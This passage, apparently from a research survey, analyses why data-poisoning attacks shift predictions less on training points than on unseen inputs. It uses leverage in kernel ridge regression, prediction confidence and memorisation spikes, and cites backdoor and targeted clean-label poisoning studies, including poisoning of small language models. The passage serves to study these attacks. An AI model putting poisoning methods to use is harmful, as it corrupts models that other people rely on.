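The same poison therefore changes the prediction at an input less when the victim trains on that input, by a factor that depends only on the leverage. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model fits every label exactly and the effect at $t$ vanishes, provided $s$ stays above zero. The poison can still change predictions everywhere between the training points.

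### What happens at other inputs

Adding $t$ also changes the poison's effect elsewhere. At another input $x$, with remaining covariance $c$ between $x$ and $t$, the effect becomes

$$E(x)=e(x)-\frac{c}{s+\lambda}\,e(t)$$

Suppose that $s=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, so that $h=0.83$, and that without $t$ the poison would shift the score by 0.6 at every input.

| Input | Covariance with $t$ | Effect without $t$ | Effect with $t$ |
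|---|---|---|---|
| The training point $t$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A close neighbour, unseen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| An unrelated input, unseen | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The correct label protects the neighbour almost as well as the training point, as in *Truth Serum*, where a correctly labelled original also protected a similar picture. An unseen input can even be better protected than $t$ itself. If the covariance were 0.6, for example, the effect there would be zero. The factor $1-h$ guarantees a smaller effect only when the same input is compared with and without training on it, so comparisons between different inputs have to rely on averages.

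Comparing average effects is enough to explain the attack gap. If a model is trained without a randomly chosen training point $t$, then $t$ is like any other unseen input from the same source. So if the attacker did not tune the poison on $t$, $e(t)$ is on average the poison's effect on an unseen input, apart from the slight difference made by having one fewer training example. If all training points have leverage $h$, such a poison moves their predictions, on average, $1-h$ times as far as it moves predictions on unseen inputs.

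Tuning works in the other direction. Suppose that a poison tuned on $t$ would move it $g$ times as far as it moves other unseen inputs if the victim did not train on $t$. With $t$ in the training set, the ratio falls to $(1-h)g$, so the gap is negative whenever

$$g<\frac{1}{1-h}$$

With $h=0.83$, tuning would have to multiply the effect by more than six to make the gap positive. Tuning an attack on one chosen image could easily do so, since many such attacks hardly change other predictions. An attack tuned on the average of thousands of training points probably has a much smaller $g$, because a change that damages so many predictions is likely to damage similar unseen ones too. Under this explanation, negative gaps should therefore occur mainly with availability attacks.

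The difference looks larger when measured in loss. Training on $t$ multiplies the error there by $1-h$ in both the clean and the poisoned model, so it multiplies the rise in squared error by $(1-h)^2$. In the example above, suppose that without $t$ in the training set, the poison increases the error at $t$ from 0.3 to 0.9. The squared error then rises by 0.72. With $t$ in the training set, the error goes from 0.05 to 0.15, so the score moves a sixth as far and the squared error rises by 0.02, a thirty-sixth as much.

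### How large leverage is, and what changes it

The leverages in a training set have a fixed total. In linear regression without a penalty, they add up to the number of independent directions in the data, which cannot exceed the number of input features. *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014) gives the total for kernel ridge regression, called the effective dimension, which measures how many independent patterns the model can fit at a given penalty. The average leverage is the effective dimension divided by the number of training examples.

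This average is tiny in a small linear model. The MNIST dataset has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, so the average leverage is at most 0.013. A label-only poison would therefore move the prediction on a typical training digit about 99% as far as it would if that digit were absent from the training set. This effect can cause a large gap only in a model flexible enough to fit nearly any set of labels, with an effective dimension close to the number of examples. Raising $\lambda$ lowers every leverage, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that their membership test did little better than guessing, with or without poison, once they penalised large weights.

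The victim can also change leverage by counting one point more or less heavily in the loss. If $t$ has weight $w$, where 1 is normal, the fraction of the poison effect that survives there is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+ws}$$

With $s=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$ as before:

| Weight on $t$ | Leverage | Surviving fraction | Effect at $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
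| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The formula follows from a lemma in *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (2014) about how leverage changes when one row of a data table gets less weight. The first half unit of weight provides most of the protection.

### Poisons that add or alter inputs

The same lemma shows that reducing the weight of one row raises the leverage of every other row, or leaves it unchanged. Adding a poisoned example does the reverse, so it can weaken the pull of clean labels. Let $h'$ be the leverage of $t$ after the poisoning. For any poison that leaves $t$ alone, the effect becomes

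$$E(t)=(1-h')\,e(t)+(h'-h)\big(y-f_{-t}(t)\big)$$

where $f_{-t}(t)$ is still the clean model's prediction. The extra term exists because the label had already raised the prediction at $t$ before the attack, and some of that increase disappears when leverage falls.

How far the leverage of $t$ falls depends on how closely the poisoned examples are related to it. In the running example, one exact copy of $t$ with a wrong label reduces its leverage from 0.83 to 0.45. Sixteen copies reduce it to 0.06, because the correct label is then only one of 17 for the same input. If the 16 poisoned examples are instead identical to the close neighbour, which has $c=0.4$ and the same variance as $t$ (0.5), the leverage falls only to 0.65. Poisoned examples unrelated to $t$ don't change its leverage.

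The extra term can reverse the result. Suppose the correct score at $t$ is 1, the attacker adds exact copies of $t$ labelled 0, and a clean model trained without $t$ predicts either 0.9 or 0.5 at $t$.

| Clean prediction without $t$ | Copies added | Fall as a non-member | Fall as a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

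For a point that the model would get right anyway, poisoning lowers the member's score less than the non-member's, although the difference nearly disappears with eight copies. For a hard point, eight copies lower the member's score much more, because training on its label had raised the score to 0.92 and left more room to fall. The member still ends up with the higher score in every row. Comparing only the scores after poisoning would therefore make members look more resistant, even when the poison lowered their scores more.

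Clean-label attacks alter inputs. Moving a poisoned input towards $t$ lowers the variance left at $t$, while moving a nearby input away raises it. The formula with $h'$ still applies in both cases.

### When neural networks behave like kernels

Kernel regression has a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a neural network usually learns its own. The connection comes from approximating the network near its starting parameters $\theta_0$:

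$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The approximation is linear in the parameters, so training it with squared error is kernel regression. The kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, is the dot product of the gradients of the model's output at two inputs. Two inputs count as similar if changing the parameters would shift their predictions together.

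For standard networks, the approximation becomes exact as their width goes to infinity, because each parameter then barely has to change. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls this the lazy regime and contrasts it with a rich regime, in which the network's internal representations adapt to the task. The regime depends on the width, the learning rate and the scale of the initial parameters. Bachmann and colleagues point out that if the victim trains only the last layer, the model is linear in its trainable parameters at any width. The leverage formulas then hold exactly for squared error with a ridge penalty.

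Kernel ridge regression can also approximately describe fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared distance between a model's parameters and their pretrained values. The paper proves that this penalty limits how far the parameters can move, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, the corresponding bound grows in proportion to training time. The paper also bounds the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, which makes kernel ridge regression a reasonable description when the penalty is strong enough. Strengthening the penalty makes this description more accurate, but it also reduces the protection that the description predicts, because the penalty plays the role of $\lambda$ in the leverage formula. Kernel ridge regression doesn't always describe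 ordinary fine-tuning well.

Networks trained from scratch usually don't behave like their tangent kernels. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared a convolutional network with its tangent kernels at telling dogs from horses. Doubling the training data cut the network's test error by about 19%, compared with 14% for the infinite-width kernel and 12% for the kernel of the actual network at the start of training. Making the network very wide eventually made it worse, and its error approached that of the infinite-width kernel. The equivalence requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, and practical networks are almost never that wide.

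Vyas and colleagues also found that the tangent kernel kept changing through most of training. This undermines the derivation for label-only poisons more directly than the difference in test error does, because the derivation assumed that $s$ and $h$ depend only on the inputs. If the network learns its kernel from the labels, a label-only poison can change the leverage of a clean point. The effect at $t$ then includes the extra term from the previous calculation, which could be positive or negative.

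A partial remedy is to compute the kernel at the end of training, as *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) does for a different purpose. Leverage computed this way should describe the effect of a small poison that leaves the learned features mostly intact, but it is unreliable for a poison strong enough to make the network learn different features. Most classifiers also train with cross-entropy, where a label affects training less as the network becomes confident in it, so a point's leverage would not be constant even if the kernel were fixed.

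The kernel calculation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also does not show how far each label's protection extends, because that depends on the kernel's shape. If the kernel has a narrow spike around each training point, the label protects that point and almost nothing near it.

### Theories of poisoned linear and kernel models

Several recent papers use ridge regression to study poisoning. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse a backdoor in linear ridge regression on random data. The attacker adds a fixed pattern of size $\alpha$ to a fraction $\theta$ of the examples and flips their labels from $-1$ to $+1$. For a new input with the pattern, the output approaches a normal distribution as the dataset grows. When the ridge penalty is close to zero, its mean is

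$$\mu=\frac{2\alpha^2\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta}$$

They also give a formula for the variance. With MNIST's ratio of features to examples and a pattern of size 3, the two formulas give the attack a success rate of 56% with 0.1% poison, 92% with 1% and nearly 100% with 10%, where 50% is chance. Granziol and Flynn found a similar steep rise and plateau in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with 0.1% poison, 71% with 0.3% and 90% with 1%. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't extend to deep networks.

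Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, moves from linear models to kernels. The attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poisons at an input $\zeta$, all with the label $y_p$. At a test input $x_0$ that carries the trigger, the score changes by

$$\Delta f(x_0)=k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_p\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+k(\zeta,\zeta)\,m}$$

where $n\lambda$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the earlier formulas. The effect grows in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off. If $n\lambda=10$, both similarities are close to 1 and the label is 1, ten poisons change the score by 0.5 and ninety change it by 0.9.

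The proof assumes that clean data have a negligible influence at $x_0$. This is plausible for a trigger that no clean image contains, but can't hold at a clean training point $t$ with high leverage $h$. Including $t$ in the training set multiplies the remaining covariance between $t$ and the poison by $1-h$, and the assumption removes this factor. Granziol's formula therefore suits unseen inputs but would overstate the poison's effect on clean training points.

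The paper's main result concerns what Granziol calls the near-clone regime, in which the kernel treats the triggered input and the poison as almost identical. Some defences look for poisoning by measuring how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale $\ell$, and a distance $r$ between the triggered input and the poison, the main part of this curvature is

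$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

For $\ell=1$ and $r=0.1$, the poison keeps more than 99% of the effect it would have on an exact copy, but the curvature is only about a hundredth of the squared effect, so a defence based on curvature could miss the poison. A linear kernel has no such regime.

Granziol looked for near-clones in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. For clean images, the average features of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from those of the attacker's target class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. The network had learned to represent triggered images much like images of the target class, so the poison also changed similarities that are constant in a fixed-kernel theory.

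How much poisoning changes a clean training point's leverage depends on whether the point is nearly identical to the poison. An ordinary picture without the trigger may not be, so its leverage may hardly change. But if the training set contains mislabelled copies of a clean picture, the poison is identical to it and its leverage falls sharply, as in the example with 16 copies.

Granziol also tested a defence that penalises the sensitivity of the network's loss to small changes in the input. In the kernel model, this penalty provably reduces the effective dimension, and so the average leverage, while increasing the error on the training set. With 2% poison and the strongest penalty reported for this comparison, the attack succeeded 7% of the time after 90 epochs and 71% after 450. In kernel regression, longer training acts much like a smaller ridge penalty, which raises leverage. Longer training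 could therefore increase a poison's effect on unseen inputs while giving clean training points more protection, though Granziol measured only the effect on triggered test images.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies overall damage instead of a backdoor. In its simplified regression model, each input belongs to one of $P$ groups, and each group has its own parameter. With $D$ training examples, the number of clean examples in a group follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is close to $D/P$ when there is little poison. If $P=D$, about 37% of groups have no clean example, so a poisoned example in one of those groups has no clean label to counteract it.

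An unseen input can fall into one of these groups, but a clean training point never can, because its own group contains at least that point. This advantage almost disappears when there are ten times as many examples as groups, because only about 1 group in 20,000 is then empty. Halder and colleagues calculate the average loss on fresh clean data, not on training points. They find, for example, that for one moderately heavy-tailed distribution of inputs (tail exponent 3), the damage grows with the poison rate $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon^{0.6}$ when the ratio of groups to examples is fixed, but as $\varepsilon^{1.33}$ when data are plentiful. Small amounts of poison therefore harm unseen inputs most under the same conditions in which a training point's own label should protect it most.

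## Explanation two: confident predictions are harder to move

A poison can shift the scores of two inputs by the same amount and still change one probability far more than the other. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, a moderate shift barely changes that probability and doesn't change the predicted label. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 on training points, so clean training points could appear less affected by a poison even if their scores moved as far as those of unseen inputs. Unlike leverage, this explanation requires only that the point's own label makes the clean network confident, not that it counteracts the poison.

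### How training raises confidence

With two classes, the log-odds of the correct class are $\varphi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. This equals the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-\varphi})$, which keeps falling as $\varphi$ grows but never reaches zero, so larger logits lower the training loss even after the network classifies every training example correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) considers linear classifiers trained without a penalty on large weights, on data that some linear classifier gets entirely right. It proves that gradient descent moves very slowly towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. On such data the logits grow without limit and the classifier becomes severely overconfident, as *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*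 (2026) notes.

The growth slows because examples the model already predicts confidently change the parameters less. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* that, for two classes, the size of an example's gradient is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.90 and 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. In a model whose only parameter is $\varphi$, with a small fixed learning rate, going from 0.5 to 0.999 takes about a hundred times as many steps as going from 0.5 to 0.90. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, can stop the growth. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) found in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that once a network has memorised its training set, weight decay and a small constant in the optimiser Adam together limit the size of the logits.

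Unseen inputs gain confidence too, because scaling up all the logits by the same factor raises the probability of every correct prediction. The difference in confidence between members and non-members can therefore be quite uneven across inputs. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, kept another 25,000 as non-members, and ranked all of them by loss. Only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were members, but the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The network was extremely confident about some images from both groups, and the groups differed most clearly among the images with the highest loss. If starting confidence does make the attack gap negative, a minority of uncertain unseen inputs may account for much of the gap.

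### The same shift on three scales

A probability of 0.999 corresponds to log-odds of 6.9, and a probability of 0.90 to log-odds of 2.2. Subtracting 2 from both log-odds lowers the first probability to 0.993 and the second to 0.55. The table also shows the effect of two larger shifts.

| Shift in log-odds | 0.999 becomes | 0.90 becomes | Rise in loss from 0.999 | Rise in loss from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
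| −2 | 0.993 | 0.55 | 0.006 | 0.49 |
| −5 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 2.76 |
| −10 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 3.14 | 7.70 |

Suppose the first input is a typical tuned training point, the second is a typical unseen input, and the poison lowers the log-odds of both by 2. The attack gap is zero in log-odds, −0.34 in probability and −0.49 in loss. An experimenter who measured only the loss would find a clearly negative gap, even though the poison had shifted both log-odds equally.

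When change is measured by loss, shifting both predictions' log-odds down by the same amount always gives a negative gap, because the loss curve gets steeper as the log-odds fall. Probability doesn't always give a negative gap. A shift of −10 lowers the confident prediction's probability by 0.96 and the other's by 0.90, because the other started at only 0.90. A label flips when the downward shift is larger than the starting log-odds, so a shift between 2.2 and 6.9 flips the less confident prediction's label and leaves the confident one's unchanged.

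Log-odds are therefore the natural scale for checking this explanation. Carlini and colleagues chose log-odds for a related reason. The probabilities that networks gave to the correct class clustered near 0 and 1, and the losses were skewed, but the log-odds roughly followed a bell curve.

A stronger claim is that a poison shifts even the log-odds less when a prediction is confident. The influence formula gives no direct reason to expect this. The gradient of the target's loss contains the factor $1-p$, which makes the effect on the loss small when the prediction is confident, but the gradient of the log-odds lacks that factor, so the target's confidence doesn't enter the formula directly. A smaller shift in log-odds would need some other cause, such as many similar training examples that support the same label.

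A training point's own label could also help counteract the poison, but it has little effect while the prediction is very confident. With cross-entropy loss, the label's pull on the log-odds is proportional to $1-p$, where $p is the probability the model gives that label. This factor is 0.001 at a probability of 0.999 and only 0.007 after the poison has lowered the probability to 0.993, compared with 0.45 at a probability of 0.55. A clean label would therefore counteract the poison mostly after the poison had already lowered the model's confidence.

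### Small edits to images, ciphers and stories

In *Infusion*, Rosser and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks made the attacker's class the top prediction in 37.35% of 2,000 runs, up from 10.0% before the attack. The starting figure was 10% because the researchers targeted all ten classes for each test image, including the one the network already predicted. In the 1,800 runs that targeted a different class, the attack changed the prediction to the attacker's class 547 times, or 30%.

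On average, the probability of the chosen class rose by 0.232 (standard deviation 0.276) and its log-odds rose by 5.14 (standard deviation 1.80). The spread was larger than the average in probability, but only about a third of the average in log-odds. A rise of 5.14 multiplies the odds by about 170, which would take a class from 10% to 95%, from 0.1% to 15%, or from 0.001% to 0.2%. Much of the variation in the probability increases probably came from differences in starting probability, as the claim about scales implies. These averages don't rule out the stronger claim, because they don't relate the size of each shift to the network's starting confidence.

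The researchers also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The attacker wanted the model to use a different shift from the one in the prompt. In one example with a 29-letter alphabet, the prompt specified a shift of 16 places and the attacker wanted 9. The poison raised the log-probability of the attacker's answer relative to the correct one by 2.24, more than for any other wrong answer. This multiplied the odds of the attacker's answer against the correct one by about nine, but the model remained almost as confident in the correct answer as before, so its output did not change.

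Across all 1,517 cipher experiments, the model's original loss on an answer correlated with the change in that loss (0.36 for a 26-letter alphabet and 0.65 for a 29-letter one). Rosser and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly amplifies behaviour the model already has some tendency towards. This is modest evidence for the stronger claim, since the loss on a very unlikely answer is already close to a log-odds scale. The structure of the task also mattered. With 26 letters, the attack did better when the difference between the two moves shared a factor with 26, which has no obvious connection to confidence. The attack also directly altered the model's internal representation of the training text, which a real attacker couldn't do.

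In a more realistic test, the researchers used a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They tried to make the model prefer one animal word to another, such as "cat" where "bee" was correct, by changing about 19 tokens (words or parts of words) in each of 100 stories and repeating the last 1,000 training steps. Across 90 pairs of animal words, the promoted word gained significantly more probability than the eight animal words outside the pair, but it overtook the correct word at only about 0.1% of positions.

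Confidence is one plausible reason for this result, but the story experiments also differed from the image experiments in other ways. The poison was a smaller fraction of the training data, the influence estimates were less accurate, and the attacker had to replace whole tokens instead of adjusting pixels slightly. The results show that an attack can raise a probability without changing predictions, but they don't isolate the effect of confidence.

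### Which unseen inputs are easiest to poison?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They tried to make a CIFAR-10 network classify test images of airplanes as frogs. For each airplane, they added 50 altered frog images to the training data, each with a faint copy of the airplane laid over it, and retrained all the network's layers. The attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly with the lowest confidence.

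With only 50 low-confidence targets, a difference of 17 percentage points could be partly chance. Shafahi and colleagues also give two reasons to expect a difference, and only the first is about confidence. First, a prediction near the boundary between two classes needs a smaller change to flip. Second, unusual images tend to have few training examples nearby, so the boundary can move around them without making the network wrong on much else. Having few nearby examples could make the scores of low-confidence images move further and their labels easier to flip.

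*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, is a much larger study of the same question. William Xu and colleagues wanted to predict, without running any attacks, which test images would be hard to poison. In their initial test on 100 images of planes, gradient matching had an average success rate of 79%. The attack worked in all eight trials for 59% of the combinations of image and chosen class, but for 17% it worked in fewer than 40% of trials.

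Their first predictor measures how consistently networks trained on clean data classify an image correctly during training. They trained 100 networks from different random starts for 40 epochs each, and recorded the share of the 4,000 predictions for each image that were correct. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they took the 50 most stable and the 50 least stable test images. They attacked every image eight times towards each of the nine other classes, for a total of 72,000 attacks, with 1% of the training set poisoned each time. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the stable images and 93.83% on the unstable ones.

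Part of this difference may not come from poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and chosen class, the clean network already predicted the attacker's class, and Xu and colleagues dropped these pairs when they compared the classes. A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers froze a network trained on CIFAR-100, trained only a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, and used only targets that every clean run classified correctly at the end of training. One attack succeeded on 1.2% of stable targets and 28.4% of unstable ones. A stronger attack succeeded on 49.8% of stable targets and 94.7% of unstable ones, and lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.50 and 0.75 respectively. Without the changes in log-odds, we can't tell whether the scores for stable targets moved less or only started higher.

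Stability matters more when the attacker has less poison. For dogs, which are fairly easy to poison, the success rates were:

| Share of training set poisoned | Most stable dogs | Least stable dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

In another test, adding more poison only partly offset the difficulty of attacking stable targets. Raising the poison from 1% to 5% of the training set increased success on ten stable targets only from 64% to 73%, while success on ten unstable targets was already 70% with 0.1% poison.

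These comparisons use only extreme cases, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between stability and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, although it was −0.51 for the stronger attack from the previous experiment. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, the pattern partly reversed. For one class, gradient matching succeeded 66% of the time on the most stable targets, 84% on intermediate ones and 25% on the least stable. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few images per class to fit the data well, which would make predictions during training too noisy to be informative.

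### Final confidence and the distance to a flip

When Xu and colleagues tried to make a network classify planes as birds, planes with higher final confidence were not always harder to attack, contrary to the simplest version of this explanation. The stable planes had an average final confidence of 0.9985, and the attack succeeded on 47% of attempts. The researchers then picked less stable planes on which the clean network still ended with a confidence above 0.98. These planes had an average final confidence of 0.9999, yet the attack succeeded on 91% of attempts.

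This result shows that a high final probability isn't enough to protect a prediction. It covers only predictions that were already very confident, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.999 could still matter. One possible reason high confidence didn't protect these predictions is that the victim trains from scratch on the poisoned data, so the poison never has to undo the clean network's final confidence. It affects training from the first epoch, when an unstable prediction may still be easy to change. In *Infusion*, by contrast, the victim resumed from a nearly finished network, so its predictions started out closer to their final confidence.

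Two further measures in the same study come closer to what the attacker has to achieve. The poison distance is the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean network give the target the attacker's label. For two classes and a short step, it is roughly

$$\delta\approx\frac{\varphi}{p\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\varphi\rVert^2}$$

where $\varphi$ is still the log-odds of the correct class. The distance therefore depends on how sensitive the log-odds are to the parameters as well as on how large they are. If the squared gradient is 138 for an input with a probability of 0.999 and 46 for an input with a probability of 0.99, the distances are about 0.05 and 0.10. The more confident prediction in this invented example is the easier one to flip.

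The poison budget is a lower limit on how much poison the attacker needs to make training end at the parameters reached by that step. As with decoy parameters, the poison has to cancel the clean data's gradient at those parameters, and each poisoned example can cancel only a limited amount. For each of three true classes, the table gives the averages for the attacker's classes that were hardest and easiest to induce.

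| True class | Attacker's class | Poison distance | Poison budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Hardest | 0.119 | 0.34% | 67% |
| Ship | Easiest | 0.085 | 0.23% | 93% |
| Dog | Hardest | 0.115 | 0.10% | 91% |
| Dog | Easiest | 0.102 | 0.25% | 98% |
| Horse | Hardest | 0.106 | 0.08% | 69% |
| Horse | Easiest | 0.137 | 0.12% | 87% |

For ships, both measures are correctly lower for the easier class. For dogs, the budget gives the wrong order, and for horses, both measures do. Each measure ordered the attacker's two classes correctly for eight of the ten true classes. Individual images varied a lot around these averages, but both measures still separated easy from hard targets within groups of similar stability, where the stability score was less useful.

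Work on simpler models also suggests that a prediction's fragility depends only partly on its confidence. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a text classifier's prediction. Confident predictions generally needed larger sets, but some flipped after the removal of only a few examples. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found the same for changed labels, which is closer to a poisoning attack. When their method found a set to relabel, it was often less than 2% of the training data, even for some confident predictions. The method was approximate. On film reviews, it found a set for every test example, but retraining with those labels changed flipped only about 72% of the predictions.

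Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked whole groups of inputs in linear classifiers. They compared the loss on the clean data of two models, the clean model and one that misclassified the group. When the difference was small, the attacker needed little poison. This measure suggests a distinction between training points and unseen inputs that confidence alone doesn't capture, because only mistakes on training points add directly to the loss on the clean data. The same distinction makes decoy parameters useful to an attacker.

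### Does this carry over to training points?

The attacks on neural networks in this section all targeted test images or other held-out inputs, and the researchers compared those targets with one another. In the grid of tuned and untuned members and non-members, the results belong in the top left cell. They show that confidence, or something closely related, affects how easily an attacker can change a prediction on an unseen input, but not how much of the difference between members and non-members it explains. Measuring that would require comparing members and non-members with the same starting confidence.

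The ship image from *Truth Serum* comes close to such a comparison. Clean networks were almost certain of its label whether or not they had trained on it, but after poisoning, the networks that had trained on it were generally more confident than those that hadn't. A single image can't show how common this is, though.

A network can also give an unseen image and a training image the same probability, say 0.999, for different reasons. Its confidence on the unseen image comes entirely from other images, while its confidence on the training image may come partly from that image's own label, with less support from the rest of the data. Similarly, a training image could have a stability score close to 1 because the network fits it early in every run, even if networks trained without that image would often get it wrong.

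## Explanation three: the network fits training points separately from their surroundings

Under a smooth kernel, a training point's label protects the prediction at a close neighbour from the poison almost as well as it protects the prediction at the point itself. A smooth kernel therefore can't explain a large difference between the poison's effect on a training image and its effect on an unseen image that looks nearly the same. Memorisation could, because a network that memorises fits a training point through a local correction that doesn't carry over to nearby inputs. A poison could then change predictions all around the point without changing the prediction at the point itself.

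### A smooth function with a spike at each training point

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, built a kernel that behaves this way. They added a narrow spike to an ordinary smooth kernel $k$:

$$k_\rho(x,x')=k(x,x')+\rho\,\kappa(x,x')$$

The function $\kappa$ equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and drops to almost 0 within a distance much smaller than the usual spacing between training points. The number $\rho$ is the spike's height. The model fits every training label exactly, with no ridge penalty.

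Between two different training points the spike contributes almost nothing, so the matrix of similarities becomes $K+\rho I$. Ridge regression with penalty $\rho$ inverts the same matrix, and the prediction works out as

$$f(x)\approx f_{\text{ridge}}(x)+\sum_i\big(y_i-f_{\text{ridge}}(x_i)\big)\,\kappa(x,x_i)$$

Each spike adds the difference between the label and the ridge regression prediction at that training point, so the total there equals the label. A short distance away, only the ridge prediction remains.

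The table holds two values fixed, both taken from the smooth-kernel example. The variance left at the training point $t$ is $s=0.5$, and a poison that changes only other points' labels would shift the score by 0.6 everywhere if $t$ were absent.

| Model | Effect at $t$ | Unseen, right beside $t$ | Unseen, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth kernel, ridge penalty 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Spiky kernel, height 0.1, no penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
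| Spiky kernel, height 1, no penalty | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A taller spike acts like a heavier penalty on the smooth part, so the smooth part fits the label of $t$ less closely and the spike makes a larger correction. The smooth part still accounts for most of the difference between $t$ and an unrelated input when the spike's height is 0.1, but the spike accounts for two thirds of it when the height is 1.

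The network also fits poisoned points with spikes, which limits how far their effect spreads. Suppose the height is 1 and an attacker changes the labels of some close neighbours of $t$ from 1 to 0. One changed label lowers the score right beside $t$ by 0.25, four lower it by 0.57 and sixteen by 0.84, while the score at $t$ does not change. A few isolated wrong labels therefore do limited harm to unseen inputs, and a large negative gap requires many poisoned examples that shift the smooth part in the same direction.

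Exact copies are an exception. Two labels on the same input share one spike, so the model can fit only their average. Adding a single copy of $t$ labelled 0 therefore lowers the model's score on $t$ from 1 to 0.5. The attack in *Truth Serum* used exact copies, so spikes would have protected its targets less than they would have against slightly altered copies.

### Which models could fit this way?

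The comparison extends to any model whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. If the model fits every label exactly, its prediction at a training point gives that point's own label a weight of 1 and all other labels a weight of 0. Poisoning the other labels therefore doesn't change that prediction, as long as the weights stay the same. An unseen input has no training label of its own, so its prediction has to use the labels of other points. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) measures how widely the weights are spread by summing their squares. The sum is 1 if one label has all the weight and 0.1 if ten labels share it equally. For decision trees, boosting and regression on random features, the spread at unseen inputs can vary even among models that fit the training set perfectly. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measure to neural networks by treating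 each training step as approximately linear.

Statisticians call a related phenomenon benign overfitting. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) defines it as a model fitting its training data perfectly and still predicting well, even though no model of its kind could be perfect on fresh data. In linear regression, this roughly requires many input directions with small variance. The model can use those directions, like the spikes, to fit each training label with little effect on new predictions.

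Ordinary wide networks do not behave like this when the number of input dimensions is fixed. Haas and colleagues prove that if an infinitely wide network with the standard ReLU activation overfits noisy labels, its test error stays above the best possible however much data it gets. The fitted function can't change fast enough, so each noisy label it fits spoils predictions in a region with a volume of about $1/n$. Across $n$ training points, these regions add up to a fixed share of the input space. With narrower spikes around the training points, the regions shrink and the excess error can vanish.

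The researchers also made a network produce spikes by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to its activation function, with an amplitude of about 0.014. A network with 20,000 hidden units then fitted all 15 noisy training points on a circle and came close to the best possible test error, while the same network without the wave overfitted harmfully. Removing the wave after training left only the smooth part of the learned function. It is unclear how to do the same in larger architectures.

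Image networks have thousands of input dimensions, so the theorem doesn't tell us whether they form spikes. Watching them train can't tell us either. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) constructs pairs of smooth networks that train identically, with the same losses throughout, but change by different amounts at an unseen input. The second network is the first plus a bump that is zero and flat at every training point.

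### The memorisation score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how far a network's success on a training example depends on having trained on it:

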